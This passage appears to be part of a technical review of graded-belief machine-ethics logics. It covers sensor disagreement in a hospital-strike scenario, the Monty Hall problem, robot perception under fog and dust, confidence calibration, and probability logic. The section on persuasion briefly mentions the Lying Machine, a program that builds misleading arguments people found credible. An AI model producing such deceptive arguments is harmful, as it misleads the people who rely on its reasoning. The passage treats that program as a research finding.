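### Emotion, moral agency and perception

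Another objection is that morality depends on emotion and consciousness, which machines lack. Bringsjord and colleagues agree that artificial agents have neither feelings nor subjective experience, but argue that logic can still capture the structure of both, much as a physicist can formalise relativity regardless of how she experiences simultaneity. This is enough for the hospital decision, because an adjudicator can apply a rule against killing civilians without grieving for them. However, the scenario does not test the wider claim because it does not model emotion.

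A critic may also doubt that a system whose ethics come from its operating system is a genuine moral agent. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's group answers that it does intend its machines to be moral agents, even if their lack of experience makes them "zombies". The group has kept to this position. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu co-wrote, attributes to the two of them the claim that machines already are artificial moral agents. The answer doesn't change how good the adjudicator's recommendation is, but it matters more for deciding whom to blame when a recommendation is wrong.

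The objection about perception is much harder to set aside. Critics may say that the method starts only after the hard part, turning sensor data into formulas, is done. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that they took liberties here. They say that perception is outside their expertise and that they hope others will connect their work to better systems. This division of labour is generally reasonable, but nearly everything that goes wrong at the hospital is a failure of perception: one drone misses two people, another places a man on both sides of a doorway, and the radar agent mistakes an engine for a weapon. To accept their reply, the reader has to assume away most of the uncertainty that the adjudicator is there to handle.

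Finally, they consider the complaint that designers have to write the machine's knowledge by hand. They plan to connect their reasoners to databases of general knowledge, and they suggest that a reasoner could form new beliefs by itself from a stream of percepts. Databases might well supply facts about engines and weapons. It is less clear where an adjudicator would get the value of γ, or the decision to treat the net benefit as equally bad whether one civilian is inside or fifty.

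### Two reports of equal strength

Suppose one agent reports civilians inside and another, equally reliable, reports that there are none. Each claim has one believer and nobody withholds judgment, so by a strict count the adjudicator believes both at level 2. The definitions include no rule for this case.

Other systems for comparing arguments use a standard procedure due to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes. A program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments it has already accepted, and repeats this until nothing changes. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks them, the program accepts neither, and both remain undecided.

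Leaving the question undecided protects the hospital because the doctrine permits a strike only if ρ₂ holds. If the adjudicator instead had a duty to evacuate the building when civilians were inside, the same tie would leave them there. The adjudicator would then need a further rule for acting under doubt, or time to ask for another scan.

### Three weak reports against one stronger report

If three agents with poor sensors independently report civilians and one agent with a good sensor reports none, the 2021 method counts three believers against one. The claim that there are civilians therefore reaches level 3 and the opposite claim only level 2, however poor the three sensors are.

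Another of the group's published methods does not account for the quality of reports. IDCEC's procedure accounts for quality but not number, so a level 3 argument from the good sensor would defeat any number of level 1 arguments from poor ones.

A probability calculation shows why both matter. Suppose that civilians are as likely to be inside as not, that the good sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, and that each sensor is equally reliable whether or not civilians are there. The good sensor's report of "no civilians" alone then gives odds of 9 to 1 that none are inside.

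- If each poor sensor is right 60 per cent of the time, its report favours "civilians" by 1.5 to 1. Three of them together favour it by 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. The good sensor should prevail, and the chance that there are no civilians is about 73 per cent.
- If each is right 70 per cent of the time, three reports together favour "civilians" by about 12.7 to 1. The poor sensors should prevail, with a 59 per cent chance of civilians.

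With sensors that are right 60 per cent of the time, it would take six agreeing reports to outweigh the good one.

### Three reports from one faulty sensor

Suppose instead that the three agents have no sensors of their own and all rely on an image from a single low-altitude drone. Each reports civilians because the image appears to show them. Their agreement is no longer evidence that the image is right, because a fault in the drone would mislead all three.

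If the drone is right 70 per cent of the time, its image favours the presence of civilians by only about 2.3 to 1, however many agents repeat it. The good sensor's report should outweigh the image, leaving a 79 per cent chance that there are no civilians. That chance rises to 90 per cent if the drone is so faulty that its image carries no information. If the agents had instead used independent sensors, each 70 per cent reliable, the adjudicator should have concluded that civilians were probably present.

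The 2021 rules cannot distinguish these cases. In both, the adjudicator believes that three agents believe there are civilians and one believes there are none. The levels depend only on these beliefs, so the adjudicator must reach the same verdict in both cases. This is a serious gap in a method for agents that may be passing on what others told them.

The adjudicator would need to know where each report came from. The simplified calculus that Bringsjord and colleagues use for the hospital has operators only for belief and common knowledge. Full DCEC also has an operator for one agent telling another something, which a designer could use to record that the drone told all three agents what it had detected. The adjudicator could then count original percepts instead of believers. If the agents sent their arguments, as the reply about judgments requires, the shared percept would appear as a premise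 in all three arguments.

Two drones of the same model take separate images, but the same fog or software bug may cause errors in both. Counting percepts would not detect this partial dependence. *Towards Group Learning* notes that the right way to combine noisy sources depends partly on how their signals correlate, and that they also need weights that reflect their quality. An adjudicator would therefore need records of how often each sensor is wrong and how often two sensors are wrong together.

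This information is about the speakers, and some adjudicators deliberately exclude it. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a language model scores each side's logic and ethics without access to the debaters' personas, so that their identities don't influence the verdict. That makes sense for a debate, where the judge can examine the reasoning. But a report that two men are behind a wall contains little reasoning to examine, and its value depends almost entirely on the sensor that produced it.

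## The Monty Hall problem: likelihood levels where probabilities are known

The crash, the ditching and the hospital all involve probabilities that nobody can state exactly. The Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American television game show, has a right answer that anyone who accepts its rules can calculate. The Rensselaer group uses it to show that its software can distinguish a good argument from a popular bad one. The likelihood levels can also be checked against the correct probabilities.

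### The game and its answer

A contestant, Jones, faces three closed doors. One hides $1,000,000, and each of the others hides a donkey worth $1. Jones chooses Door 1. Monty, who knows where the money is, opens Door 3 to reveal a donkey and offers Jones the chance to switch to Door 2.

In the standard version, Monty always opens a door that Jones did not choose and that does not hide the prize. If two doors qualify, he picks one at random. He then always offers Jones the chance to switch. The prize is equally likely to be behind each door, so there are three equally likely cases to count.

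| Prize is behind | Monty opens | If Jones stays | If Jones switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or Door 3 | wins | loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | loses | wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | loses | wins |

Staying wins one time in three, and switching wins two times in three.

This count compares two policies before Monty has opened anything. By the time Jones decides, he has seen Door 3 open, so the last row no longer applies. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, calculate the chance at that point with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Monty opens Door 3 half the time if the prize is behind Door 1, always if it is behind Door 2, and never if it is behind Door 3. The chance that it is behind Door 2 is therefore:

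(1 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3) = 2/3

Most people think that the two closed doors are equally good, and many find this obvious.

### Why Monty's rules matter

Suppose Monty trips and knocks open one of the other two doors at random, and it reveals a donkey. This accident is as likely if the prize is behind Door 1 as if it is behind Door 2, so each of these doors now has a one-half chance of hiding the prize, and switching gains nothing. If Monty offers the switch only to contestants who have already picked the prize door, switching always loses.

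In his review of a study of how people handle the Monty Hall problem, Bringsjord (2025) insists that the host must know what is behind every door and must follow a procedure that opens a door without the prize. He calls the study fatally flawed because it states only the first condition. But the 2024 paper he co-wrote also omits the second from its statement of the puzzle. There, Monty tells Jones only that he knows what is behind each door and will open one Jones did not choose. The rule against revealing the prize appears only in the solution.

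The odds depend more on how the door is opened than on what the host knows. Bringsjord notes that an accidental opening changes the odds even if the host knows where the prize is. A machine that could never open the prize door would give the same two-thirds chance without knowing anything. The contestant's knowledge of the procedure does matter. Someone who arrives when only two doors are closed, and has no idea how the third was opened, can reasonably treat the two as equally likely to hide the prize. A cognitive calculus is well suited to representing this difference between Jones and the newcomer.

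Bringsjord also claims that the problem has "precious little to do with probability" and is mainly an exercise in proof by cases. This goes too far, because counting cases gives the right chance only if the cases are equally likely. If the producers put the money behind Door 1 in 80 per cent of games, a contestant who chose Door 1 would face the same three cases but win by switching only 20 per cent of the time.

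### The argument for staying and its level

*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* compares the case count with the usual argument for staying:

1. Jones selects Door 1, and Monty opens Door 3.
2. Two doors are left, so the prize has a probability of one half of being behind each.
3. Jones therefore has no reason to switch, and since switching takes time, it is irrational.

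The mistake in step 2 is to infer equal chances from the number of doors and ignore that Monty is twice as likely to open Door 3 when the prize is behind Door 2 as when it is behind Door 1.

The group assigns level 4 ("evident") to the conclusion that Jones should switch, using the perception rule, because the argument relies on what the agent perceives of the game. Step 2 of the argument for staying usually comes with no justification. The group suggests that one could appeal to the many people who assert it, but says this supports level 1 ("more likely than not") at most. The schema it cites for this is not among the four it printed, but is presumably the rule for reports or a similar one. By the weakest-link rule, the conclusion that Jones should stay then also has level 1, so the argument for switching defeats it.

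This is the right verdict, but the group also claims that likelihood makes it possible to pinpoint where the faulty argument goes wrong. Assigning level 1 to step 2 marks it as poorly supported but does not identify the error. A defender of staying could add that when two possibilities remain and nothing favours either, they are equally likely. A designer could easily rate that principle "evident", and the two arguments would then tie at level 4. To break the tie, someone has to point out that Monty's behaviour favours Door 2.

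The group does give this kind of explanation when it discusses a more persuasive version, the Lame-Horse Argument. You bet on one of three evenly matched horses, and during the race one of the others goes lame. Your chance of winning rises from one third to one half, and switching your bet would gain you nothing. The argument's conclusion is that the same is true of the doors. The group replies that the two situations differ because what Monty knows and intends has no counterpart in the race. Your own horse could have gone lame, whereas Monty would never have opened Jones's door. This explains the error well without using likelihood levels.

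The level of the argument for switching is also open to doubt. Jones learns from Monty, rather than by perception, that Monty knows where the prize is. Under the rule for reports, Jones believes this only at level 1, and under the weakest-link rule his conclusion that he should switch can be no stronger. The two arguments would then tie again. The group avoids this by supposing that its artificial agents have perceived the whole problem. A designer could instead enter the rules of the game as common knowledge. The verdict therefore depends on how the premises enter the calculus as well as on the reasoning.

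### What the program proved

The prize can be in three places and Jones can follow two policies, which gives six claims of the form "Jones wins". ShadowAdjudicator and ShadowProver searched for a proof of each. For the claim that switching wins if the prize is behind Door 2, the reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Monty knows that the prize is behind Door 2 and has perceived that Jones chose Door 1.
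2. He has to open a door but may not open either of those.
3. He therefore opens Door 3.
4. Jones switches to the other closed door, which is Door 2, and wins.

The software also proved that switching wins if the prize is behind Door 3 and that staying wins if it is behind Door 1. It found no proof of the other three claims, which are false. Every run in the group's three 2024 case studies took at most three seconds on an Apple laptop.

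Deriving one third and two thirds from these results requires treating each failed search as a loss and then counting. Failing to find a proof that Jones wins does not generally prove that he loses, especially when the search has a time limit. Treating the failure as a loss causes no error in such a small game, but checking the whole argument requires a proof of each loss. Such proofs would be easy to supply. For example, if the prize is behind Door 1 and Jones ends up with Door 2, he has lost.

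The group published two of the successful proofs and referred readers to Giancola's dissertation for the full set of arguments and schemata. Neither proof is the fifty-fifty argument, so they demonstrate automated reasoning by cases but not how the program would construct the argument for staying or assign it a level.

### Turning one third and two thirds into levels

Level 4 is the strength of the agent's belief that switching is the better policy. The probability of two thirds is part of the argument for that belief, so levels 4 and 1 are not translations of two thirds and one third. The group says that some dialects of IDCEC use probabilities as well as likelihoods, but none of the four printed schemata calculates with probabilities, and the probabilities in this case come from counting.

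This combination would still favour switching if the odds were 49 to 51. Suppose the agent knows that when Monty has a choice, he opens Door 3 in 96 per cent of cases. Once he opens it, the chance that the prize is behind Door 2 is 1 / (1 + 0.96), or about 51 per cent. The agent could still believe at level 4 that switching gives the better chance, because the level measures the agent's confidence in the calculation and the facts behind it, not the size of the advantage.

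The result is different if levels replace the probabilities, as Giancola recommends for everyday uncertainty. Before Monty opens a door, Jones has the same two-thirds chance of being right about each door if he believes that the prize is not behind it. Let him hold each of these beliefs at level 2. He then sees the donkey behind Door 3, and he knows that one of the three doors hides the prize. The weakest-link rule supports two conclusions:

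- The prize is not behind Door 1 (level 2) or Door 3 (level 4), so it is behind Door 2 (level 2).
- The prize is not behind Door 2 (level 2) or Door 3 (level 4), so it is behind Door 1 (level 2).

These arguments tie. If a tie reduces both conclusions to level 0, Jones has no reason to switch, and he makes the popular mistake. He could avoid it by raising his belief about Door 2 when Monty leaves that door closed, but none of the printed schemata requires this. The group's solution justifies the higher belief by counting cases.

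A designer could also calculate the probabilities first and then convert them into levels, but the group has published no conversion table. It describes the levels as fixed values, each with its own justification, and says that the usual laws of probability do not hold for them. The laws it does state conflict. It lists as a theorem that if a statement has level 5, its negation has level 0, but under its 2021 schema the negation has level −5.

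The name "more likely than not" does fix one boundary, at one half. The table below adds two possible boundaries for "likely", 60 and 75 per cent, with "unlikely" beginning at 40 and 25 per cent respectively. It includes a two-player game from *Rationality, the Bayesian standpoint, and the Monty-Hall problem* (Baratgin, 2015). In that game, a second player secretly chooses a door, and if the players' choices differ, the host opens the remaining door even if it hides the prize. If the opened door does not hide the prize, a player who does not know the other's choice has a 3/7 chance of winning by staying and a 4/7 chance by switching.

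| Version | Chance if one stays / switches | Levels if "likely" starts at 60% | Levels if "likely" starts at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 33% / 67% | −2 / 2 | −1 / 1 |
| Two players | 43% / 57% | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 |
| Monty prefers Door 3 | 49% / 51% | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 |
| Monty opens a door by accident | 50% / 50% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Four doors, Monty opens one | 25% / 37.5% | −2 / −2 | −2 / −1 |

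When only two doors are left, the levels favour the better one however small its advantage, because its chance is above a half and the other's is below. If a designer used "counterbalanced" for anything close to even, the levels would favour neither door in the 49 to 51 game. With four doors, neither chance is above a half, so whether the levels favour switching depends on where the designer puts the boundary.

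Games with the same levels can also differ in how much switching is worth. With the boundary at 75 per cent, the standard game and the 49 to 51 game have the same levels, but switching adds about $333,000 to Jones's expected winnings in the standard game and only about $20,000 in the other. If Monty charged $100,000 to switch, Jones should pay in the standard game and refuse in the 49 to 51 game.

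### Whether a checkable argument convinces people

The group chose this problem partly because a correct answer alone does not help someone who is convinced of the wrong one. If a machine only tells Jones to switch, he doesn't learn why, and he has little reason to trust it over his own judgment. He can't safely rely on experts either, since many mathematicians insisted that staying was right. An argument by cases lets Jones check each step and find the one he disagrees with. That advantage would remain even if the argument had no likelihood levels.

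The group also says that a person who receives such an argument "will be enlightened". It reports no experiment in which people read the generated arguments, and no later study appears to have tested them. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* gives reason to doubt the group's claim, because it concedes that sound arguments can fail to persuade. It also describes experiments with the Lying Machine, a 2010 program that constructs misleading arguments. People found these arguments credible even when they also saw logically valid rebuttals.

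Showing people their mistake may not be enough either. Bruckmaier and colleagues describe a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Some turned over a card they had not chosen, saw that it broke the rule, and still claimed they had not needed to turn it over.

Simpler explanations have had some success. Baratgin reports that people do better on the Monty Hall problem when the wording makes clear how the host's action depends on the contestant's choice, or when they can use a graph or physical objects. Bruckmaier and colleagues describe drawings of the three possible arrangements, meant to prompt people to count. The machine's argument contains the same cases, so its content could well help, but a formal proof may be a poor way to present it. People who solve the problem tend to have a larger working memory, and fewer succeed while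 doing another task.

Readers may also accept the steps but not the conclusion. Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, describes people who recognise that some evidence is more likely under one hypothesis than another but do not raise their probability for that hypothesis. Such a reader could agree with every step about what Monty would do and still answer that the chances are fifty-fifty.

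Bringsjord predicts that students who practise writing proofs would do better on the problem than students of probability, and he suggests asking participants to prove their answers. That would test people who write their own proofs rather than people who read a machine's. To test the group's claim, researchers could give some participants only the advice to switch, others a plain table of cases, and others the machine's full argument. They could then ask everyone for the chances when Monty opens a door by accident. Anyone who had only memorised that switching wins two times in three would get this wrong.

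## Robots with impaired perception: the PERI.2 and ARCADIA simulations

Besides the Monty Hall problem, *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* has two case studies in which a fog machine or a dust storm blocks the agents' view. These two are the closest the Rensselaer group has come to testing its calculi on uncertain sensing. The fog study uses a physical robot called PERI.2. The dust study takes place in a simulated grid world, where software agents perceive through ARCADIA, a program that models human attention.

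### A robot arm and a logic puzzle

PERI.2 consists of an industrial robot arm, a three-fingered hand with touch sensors, and three cameras that can recognise images independently, according to RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Robotics*. Its software connects a standard robot-control framework to Spectra, the planner from the ditching case. In *PERI.2 Goes to PreSchool and Beyond, in Search of AGI* (2022), Bringsjord and colleagues announced that they had started sending the robot "to school", which they see as a route to artificial general intelligence.

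Its schoolwork includes Meta-Forms, a puzzle in which the player places nine pieces on a board of three squares by three. The pieces are a triangle, a square and a circle, each in red, blue and yellow. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to arrange them, and picture clues rule out the wrong ones. One clue restricts the blue square to four locations, which becomes this formula:

B(peri2, now, LocatedAt(bluesquare, 1) ∨ LocatedAt(bluesquare, 2) ∨ LocatedAt(bluesquare, 4) ∨ LocatedAt(bluesquare, 5))

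The robot knows that other pieces occupy three of these locations. It rules out those locations one at a time, concludes that the blue square belongs at location 4, forms the intention to put it there, and does so. The paper's abstract refers to simulations, but its photographs show the real arm holding the piece and placing it correctly.

The belief in the formula has no likelihood level. Under IDCEC's perception rule, a perceived clue would produce a belief at level 4 ("evident"), and the conclusion would also be at level 4 if the other premises were at least as strong. But the deduction works without levels.

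The group says that PERI.2 *knows* where the blue square goes, because its belief is justified and true. The proof supplies the justification, but the robot has no independent way to check the truth. The researchers can confirm that location 4 is correct, but a robot working alone would have the same proof even if it had misread the clue.

Bringsjord and colleagues call this one of the most robust uses of argumentation-based AI in cognitive robotics they know of. They don't report how many puzzles the robot attempted or how often it succeeded, so the study shows that the parts can work together but not how reliably.

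### What the fog does to the proof

The researchers then used a fog machine to obscure three of the clues. PERI.2 could no longer read them, so the corresponding formulas were missing from its reasoning. The prover found no proof of where the piece belonged, and the robot could not take the next step.

Suppose the robot has ruled out locations 1 and 2 for the blue square, but fog hides the clue that would rule out location 5. The robot can prove only that the square belongs at 4 or 5. Stopping is sensible in a puzzle, where waiting does no harm and a guess has an even chance of being wrong.

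The fog study doesn't test graded belief, because the fog removes premises instead of making them doubtful, and a robot using ungraded DCEC would have stopped at the same point. In ordinary deductive logic, removing a premise can prevent a conclusion but never add one, so this kind of fog can stall the robot without leading it to any new false conclusions.

Thinner fog could be worse, because the camera might mistake a blue circle for a blue square, and the perception rule would then classify the false belief as "evident". If somebody moved a piece behind the fog, the rule that carries beliefs forward would keep PERI.2 believing at level 4 that the piece was in its old place for as long as the view remained blocked.

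A robot could respond to fog by looking again. RAIR Lab aims for PERI.2 to observe from several angles, under different lighting and at different times, and to act more cautiously when it detects that something is in the way. The fog study does not report a successful second look. Mistakes would at least be easier to detect in Meta-Forms, because a finished board has to satisfy every clue.

### How ARCADIA builds a percept

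DCEC has an operator for perceiving but no account of how an agent comes to perceive anything, which ARCADIA supplies. *Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture* (Bridewell and Bello, 2015) describes ARCADIA as a collection of small programs, called components, that work in parallel and put their results in a shared space. On each cycle, the architecture selects one result as its focus of attention and sends it to all the components, which can change what the components do next.

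It builds an object from an image in stages:

1. One component calculates which part of the image stands out most, using features such as colour, brightness and motion.
2. Another divides the image into closed regions, which are candidates for objects.
3. When a region contains the point that stands out, a third component asks the system to fixate on it.
4. If that request becomes the focus of attention, other components report properties of the region, such as its shape.
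5. One cycle later, a component combines these properties into a representation of an object.

Anything that interrupts this process can prevent the system from perceiving an object, even if the object was briefly in view. Bridewell and Bello designed ARCADIA to model people, and show that it is also prone to change blindness, the human tendency to miss visible changes in a scene. Change blindness makes ARCADIA more faithful to human vision, but would be a weakness in a surveillance drone.

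The 2015 version of ARCADIA took video or still images as input. The 2024 study uses Minigrid, a simulated grid of coloured tiles. This removes most of the difficulty of recognising things, because the designers decide what each tile represents.

### Four agents and a suspicious garage

The scenario is a new version of the 2021 hospital case. Two men are working on an unknown device in a building, in an area with a history of terrorist activity. Three robots investigate: a high-altitude drone with a scanner, a low-altitude drone with a camera, and a ground vehicle with wall-penetrating radar. Each runs ARCADIA and reports to an adjudicator, built on ShadowAdjudicator, that has to decide how likely a threat is.

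| Time | Report | Adjudicator's belief in a threat |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | The high-altitude drone perceives only the building. | 0 (counterbalanced) |
| t₁ | The low-altitude drone starts to look at the men and the device, but a dust cloud blocks its view. | 0 (counterbalanced) |
| t₂ | The radar vehicle perceives two men around the device. | 1 (more likely than not) |
| t₃ | The dust clears, and the low-altitude drone perceives a car engine. | −2 (unlikely) |

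At t₀ the high-altitude drone has seen a wall, and the adjudicator draws no conclusion about what is behind it. This is an improvement on its 2021 predecessor, which counted the drone's failure to detect anyone as a vote against the strike.

The dust at t₁ works like the thick fog around PERI.2. It hides the device but does not make it look like something else. ARCADIA turns its attention to the cloud and reports it, which could help a human understand why the drone saw nothing. But the printed rules assign level 0 whenever an agent perceives neither a threat nor the absence of one, so the level would be the same without that report.

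### One percept from sensor to verdict

The radar report at t₂ shows how the adjudicator obtains its levels. Write p for "there is a threat".

1. The designers place tiles for the men and the device, and the radar vehicle follows a predetermined sequence of movements. (By hand.)
2. ARCADIA detects the tiles, attends to them and builds representations of objects. (Automatic.)
3. The vehicle sends these percepts to the adjudicator. (Automatic.)
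4. The adjudicator applies a rule that treats what the radar perceived as a threat, giving P(radar, t₂, p). (Automatic, using a rule written by hand.)
5. The perception rule gives B⁴(radar, t₂, p). (Automatic, with the same level for every percept.)
6. The adjudicator multiplies this level by the radar's weight, ¼, to get 1. (Automatic, using a weight written by hand.)
7. It compares this with the weighted levels from the two drones, both 0, and takes the largest. It therefore believes p at level 1. (Automatic.)

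The published formula for the radar's percept contains ¬p instead of p. This must be a misprint, since it would lead to level −1.

The weights are ¼ for the scanner, ¼ for the radar and ½ for the camera. They let a designer trust one sensor more than another, which the perception rule alone does not allow. But Bringsjord and colleagues do not derive the weights from tests of the sensors, and each weight stays the same in all conditions, so a camera would have the same weight in thin dust as in clear air.

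Multiplying levels by these weights also conflicts with the group's description of the levels as fixed values that are not real numbers. The multiplication works in this scenario because every percept has level 4, and a quarter and a half of 4 are whole numbers. A belief at level 3 would become ¾ or 1½, neither of which is on the scale.

The paper prints the derivation only for t₂, but the same rule can explain t₃ if belief in p at one level counts as belief in ¬p at the opposite level for all the agents:

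- For p, the weighted levels are 1 from the radar, 0 from the scanner and −2 from the camera. The largest is 1.
- For ¬p, they are −1, 0 and 2. The largest is 2.

The adjudicator now has a level 1 argument that there is a threat and a level 2 argument that there isn't. The stronger argument prevails, so the adjudicator's belief in a threat has level −2, as reported. This part of the study does use graded belief to resolve a conflict between two percepts, and the adjudicator reaches the right answer.

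The designers still have to disable DCEC's inference from perceiving to knowing, or the radar's p and the camera's ¬p would both become facts. Bringsjord and colleagues give the adjudicator "full command" of both calculi but don't explain how it avoids this contradiction.

Step 4 deserves more scrutiny than the logic that follows it. A radar that detects only outlines may produce much the same image of two men repairing an engine as of two men building a bomb. Suppose that one in 20 such pairs is building a bomb, and that the rule in step 4 flags every bomb but also half the harmless devices. Out of 200 pairs, it flags all ten with bombs and 95 of the 190 without. The chance of a bomb after a radar report is then 10 in 105, or just under 10 per cent, but the adjudicator rates it "more likely than not".

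### Turning a score into a level

Neither study converts an image classifier's scores into percepts, a step most real robots would need. A classifier usually attaches a score to its output, such as 0.93 for "blue square". IDCEC's perception operator doesn't take a score, so a designer has to choose a cut-off. A reading that scores above it becomes a percept at level 4, and one that scores below it is discarded.

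A designer could keep more of the information by converting ranges of scores into different levels. For illustration, let scores of at least 95 per cent give level 4, scores from 80 to 95 give level 3, and scores from 60 to 80 give level 2. This makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the classifier is right. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which studies robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements, defines perfect calibration as:

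P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

Here C is the robot's reported confidence, and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The robot should succeed on nine in ten of the trials on which it reports 90 per cent confidence.

Researchers can check a classifier's calibration by sorting its predictions into bins by score and comparing the average score in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct. A graph of the results is called a reliability diagram. *Grasp-HGN* (2025), on a robotic grasping system, describes this method and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If one bin has 600 predictions with an average score of 95 per cent and 80 per cent are correct, and another has 400 with an average score of 60 per cent and 55 per cent are correct, the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

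Suppose that fog makes PERI.2's camera overconfident, so that it gives its readings a score of 97 per cent when only 70 per cent are right. Each reading then enters the logic as "evident", although its accuracy justifies only "likely".

Later steps in the proof can't correct this. The deduction about the blue square needs four readings, one for the clue and one for each occupied location. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. It would have been 89 per cent if the scores had been accurate. The weakest-link rule gives the conclusion level 4 in both cases.

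Comparing arguments can make matters worse. Let a second camera have an honest score of 85 per cent, which gives its readings level 3. Suppose there are only two possible shapes, and the cameras make mistakes independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

- The foggy camera is wrong and the second is right in 0.3 × 0.85 = 25.5 per cent of cases.
- The foggy camera is right and the second is wrong in 0.7 × 0.15 = 10.5 per cent.

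The second camera is therefore right in 71 per cent of their disagreements, but the adjudicator always follows the foggy camera because its level is 4 and the second camera's is only 3.

### How far current scores can be trusted

Recent studies suggest that a designer should not use raw scores in this way. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* found miscalibration in its robot policies and proposed two lightweight remedies: combining the robot's confidence across differently worded instructions, and rescaling it separately for the different parts of an action. *Grasp-HGN* also treats recalibration as necessary because its specialised model is overconfident.

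*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) uses 13 datasets to test seven models that estimate three-dimensional shapes from images. The models were overconfident wherever the true shapes were available for comparison, and most overconfident where their confidence was highest. This is especially bad for a scheme that reserves its top levels for the highest scores. A simple correction removed most of the overconfidence across a dataset, but it wasn't right for individual scenes, and a robot needs accurate confidence in the particular scene it is working in.

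One result in the audit does favour levels. Within a single image, every model's confidence tended to be lower where its errors were larger. A scale that only ranks beliefs could use this ordering even if the confidence values themselves were wrong. But an adjudicator often has to compare different sensors looking at different scenes, and it can't use a ranking within each image to decide which sensor to believe.

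Recalibration can't solve every problem that bad weather causes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a test on foggy street images in which recalibration improved the match between confidence and accuracy, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In another study it reviews, a detector was trained on one set of driving images and tested on another, and most of its errors were missed objects. Both studies set their cut-offs using data from the original conditions, so the cut-offs can't guarantee how many objects a detector will miss in new conditions.

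When perception misses an object, the logic receives no percept, so there is no score to recalibrate. The same is true of PERI.2's hidden clues, but missing an object is much more dangerous on a road than in a puzzle. A car that assumes its lane is clear unless it perceives an obstacle will drive on when fog hides a pedestrian.

Even an accurate confidence score would not measure danger. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) analysed 973 detections by a system that steers robots around obstacles. Detection confidence explained 9.1 per cent of the variation in risk, while distance to the nearest obstacle explained 36.8 per cent. Safety margins based on confidence would have been smallest for the closest and most dangerous class of object.

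In the same study, 89 detections had no usable confidence score. The system kept them and treated them as maximally uncertain, because discarding them would have removed real obstacles from its map. A designer who converted a missing score into level 0 would also need a rule that makes the robot avoid the location of that detection.

### Whether either study contains an ethical decision

PERI.2's puzzle has no ethical content, since the worst outcome is a misplaced piece. RAIR Lab also plans to have the robot bend a splint around a fake arm, as practice for field medicine. On a real patient, misjudging a limb's position could cause injury, and the robot would have to weigh the risk of acting without a clear view against the harm of delay.

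The dust study is titled "A life-and-death multi-agent decision", but its adjudicator decides only how likely a threat is and leaves the response to humans. The hospital case applied the doctrine of double effect, but the published rules for the garage contain no obligations, ethical principle or measure of harm.

The humans' actions at t₂ could matter a great deal. As at the hospital, two men with a car engine look like a threat on radar alone. If the dust had lasted, the adjudicator's belief would have stayed at level 1.

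A designer who added duties to this system would also have to account for its weights. No percept has a level above 4 and no sensor has a weight above ½, so the percepts can never raise the adjudicator's belief above level 2. A rule that permitted force only when a threat was "overwhelmingly likely" (level 3) would never permit it, which might be desirable. But a duty to evacuate the neighbours that required the same level of belief would never apply either, even if all three agents clearly saw a bomb.

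## How probability and other graded logics handle the same problems

Many systems besides IDCEC attach grades to logical statements, including probability logic, belief functions, possibility theory, ranking theory and Pollock's program OSCAR. They differ in what the grades mean and in how the grades combine. A small example is enough to compare them.

A care robot finds a resident lying on her carpet. She may have fallen, or she may be doing back exercises. The robot could lift her, but that would be dangerous if she had broken a hip. F stands for "she has fallen" and S for "lifting her would be safe". The designer has estimated the harm of each action.

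| Action | Harm |
|---|---|
| Lift her | 100 if lifting is unsafe, otherwise 0 |
| Call a nurse | 10, for the wait or the wasted visit |
| Leave her alone | 100 if she has fallen, otherwise 0 |

In IDCEC, the designer might rate both F and S as "likely" (level 2). The weakest-link rule then gives the robot a level 2 belief that she has fallen and lifting her is safe. If the robot simply acts on that belief, as the car in the Tempe proposal acted on its stronger argument, it lifts her.

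### Probability logic and expected harm

Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* describes two ways to add probabilities to first-order logic. One expresses statistics, such as "80 per cent of residents found on the floor have fallen". The other assigns probabilities to possible worlds to express degrees of belief about a particular case, such as "the probability that this resident has fallen is 0.8". A combined logic can contain both statements, but the designer needs a further assumption to derive the degree of belief from the statistic, for example that this resident is typical of those found on the floor.

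Suppose that F has a probability of 0.8 and S has a probability of 0.7. The expected harms are:

- Lift her: 0.3 × 100 = 30.
- Call a nurse: 10.
- Leave her alone: 0.8 × 100 = 80.

The robot should call a nurse. Lifting her would be better only if the chance that it was unsafe were below 10 per cent.

When the robot combines the two statements, their separate probabilities only set limits on the joint one:

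P(F) + P(S) − 1 ≤ P(F ∧ S) ≤ the smaller of P(F) and P(S)

The chance that she has fallen and that lifting her is safe therefore lies between 50 and 70 per cent. If the two are independent, it is 56 per cent. The robot can reason with the whole range, and a designer who cannot justify an exact figure can enter a constraint such as P(F) ≥ 0.6.

The drawback is that no prover is guaranteed to find a proof of every valid formula in full first-order probability logic, however long it searches. Halpern shows that these logics have no complete set of axioms in general, although restricted versions do. Ordinary first-order logic has a complete set, so a prover that searches long enough will find a proof of any valid formula.

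### Belief functions and uncommitted weight

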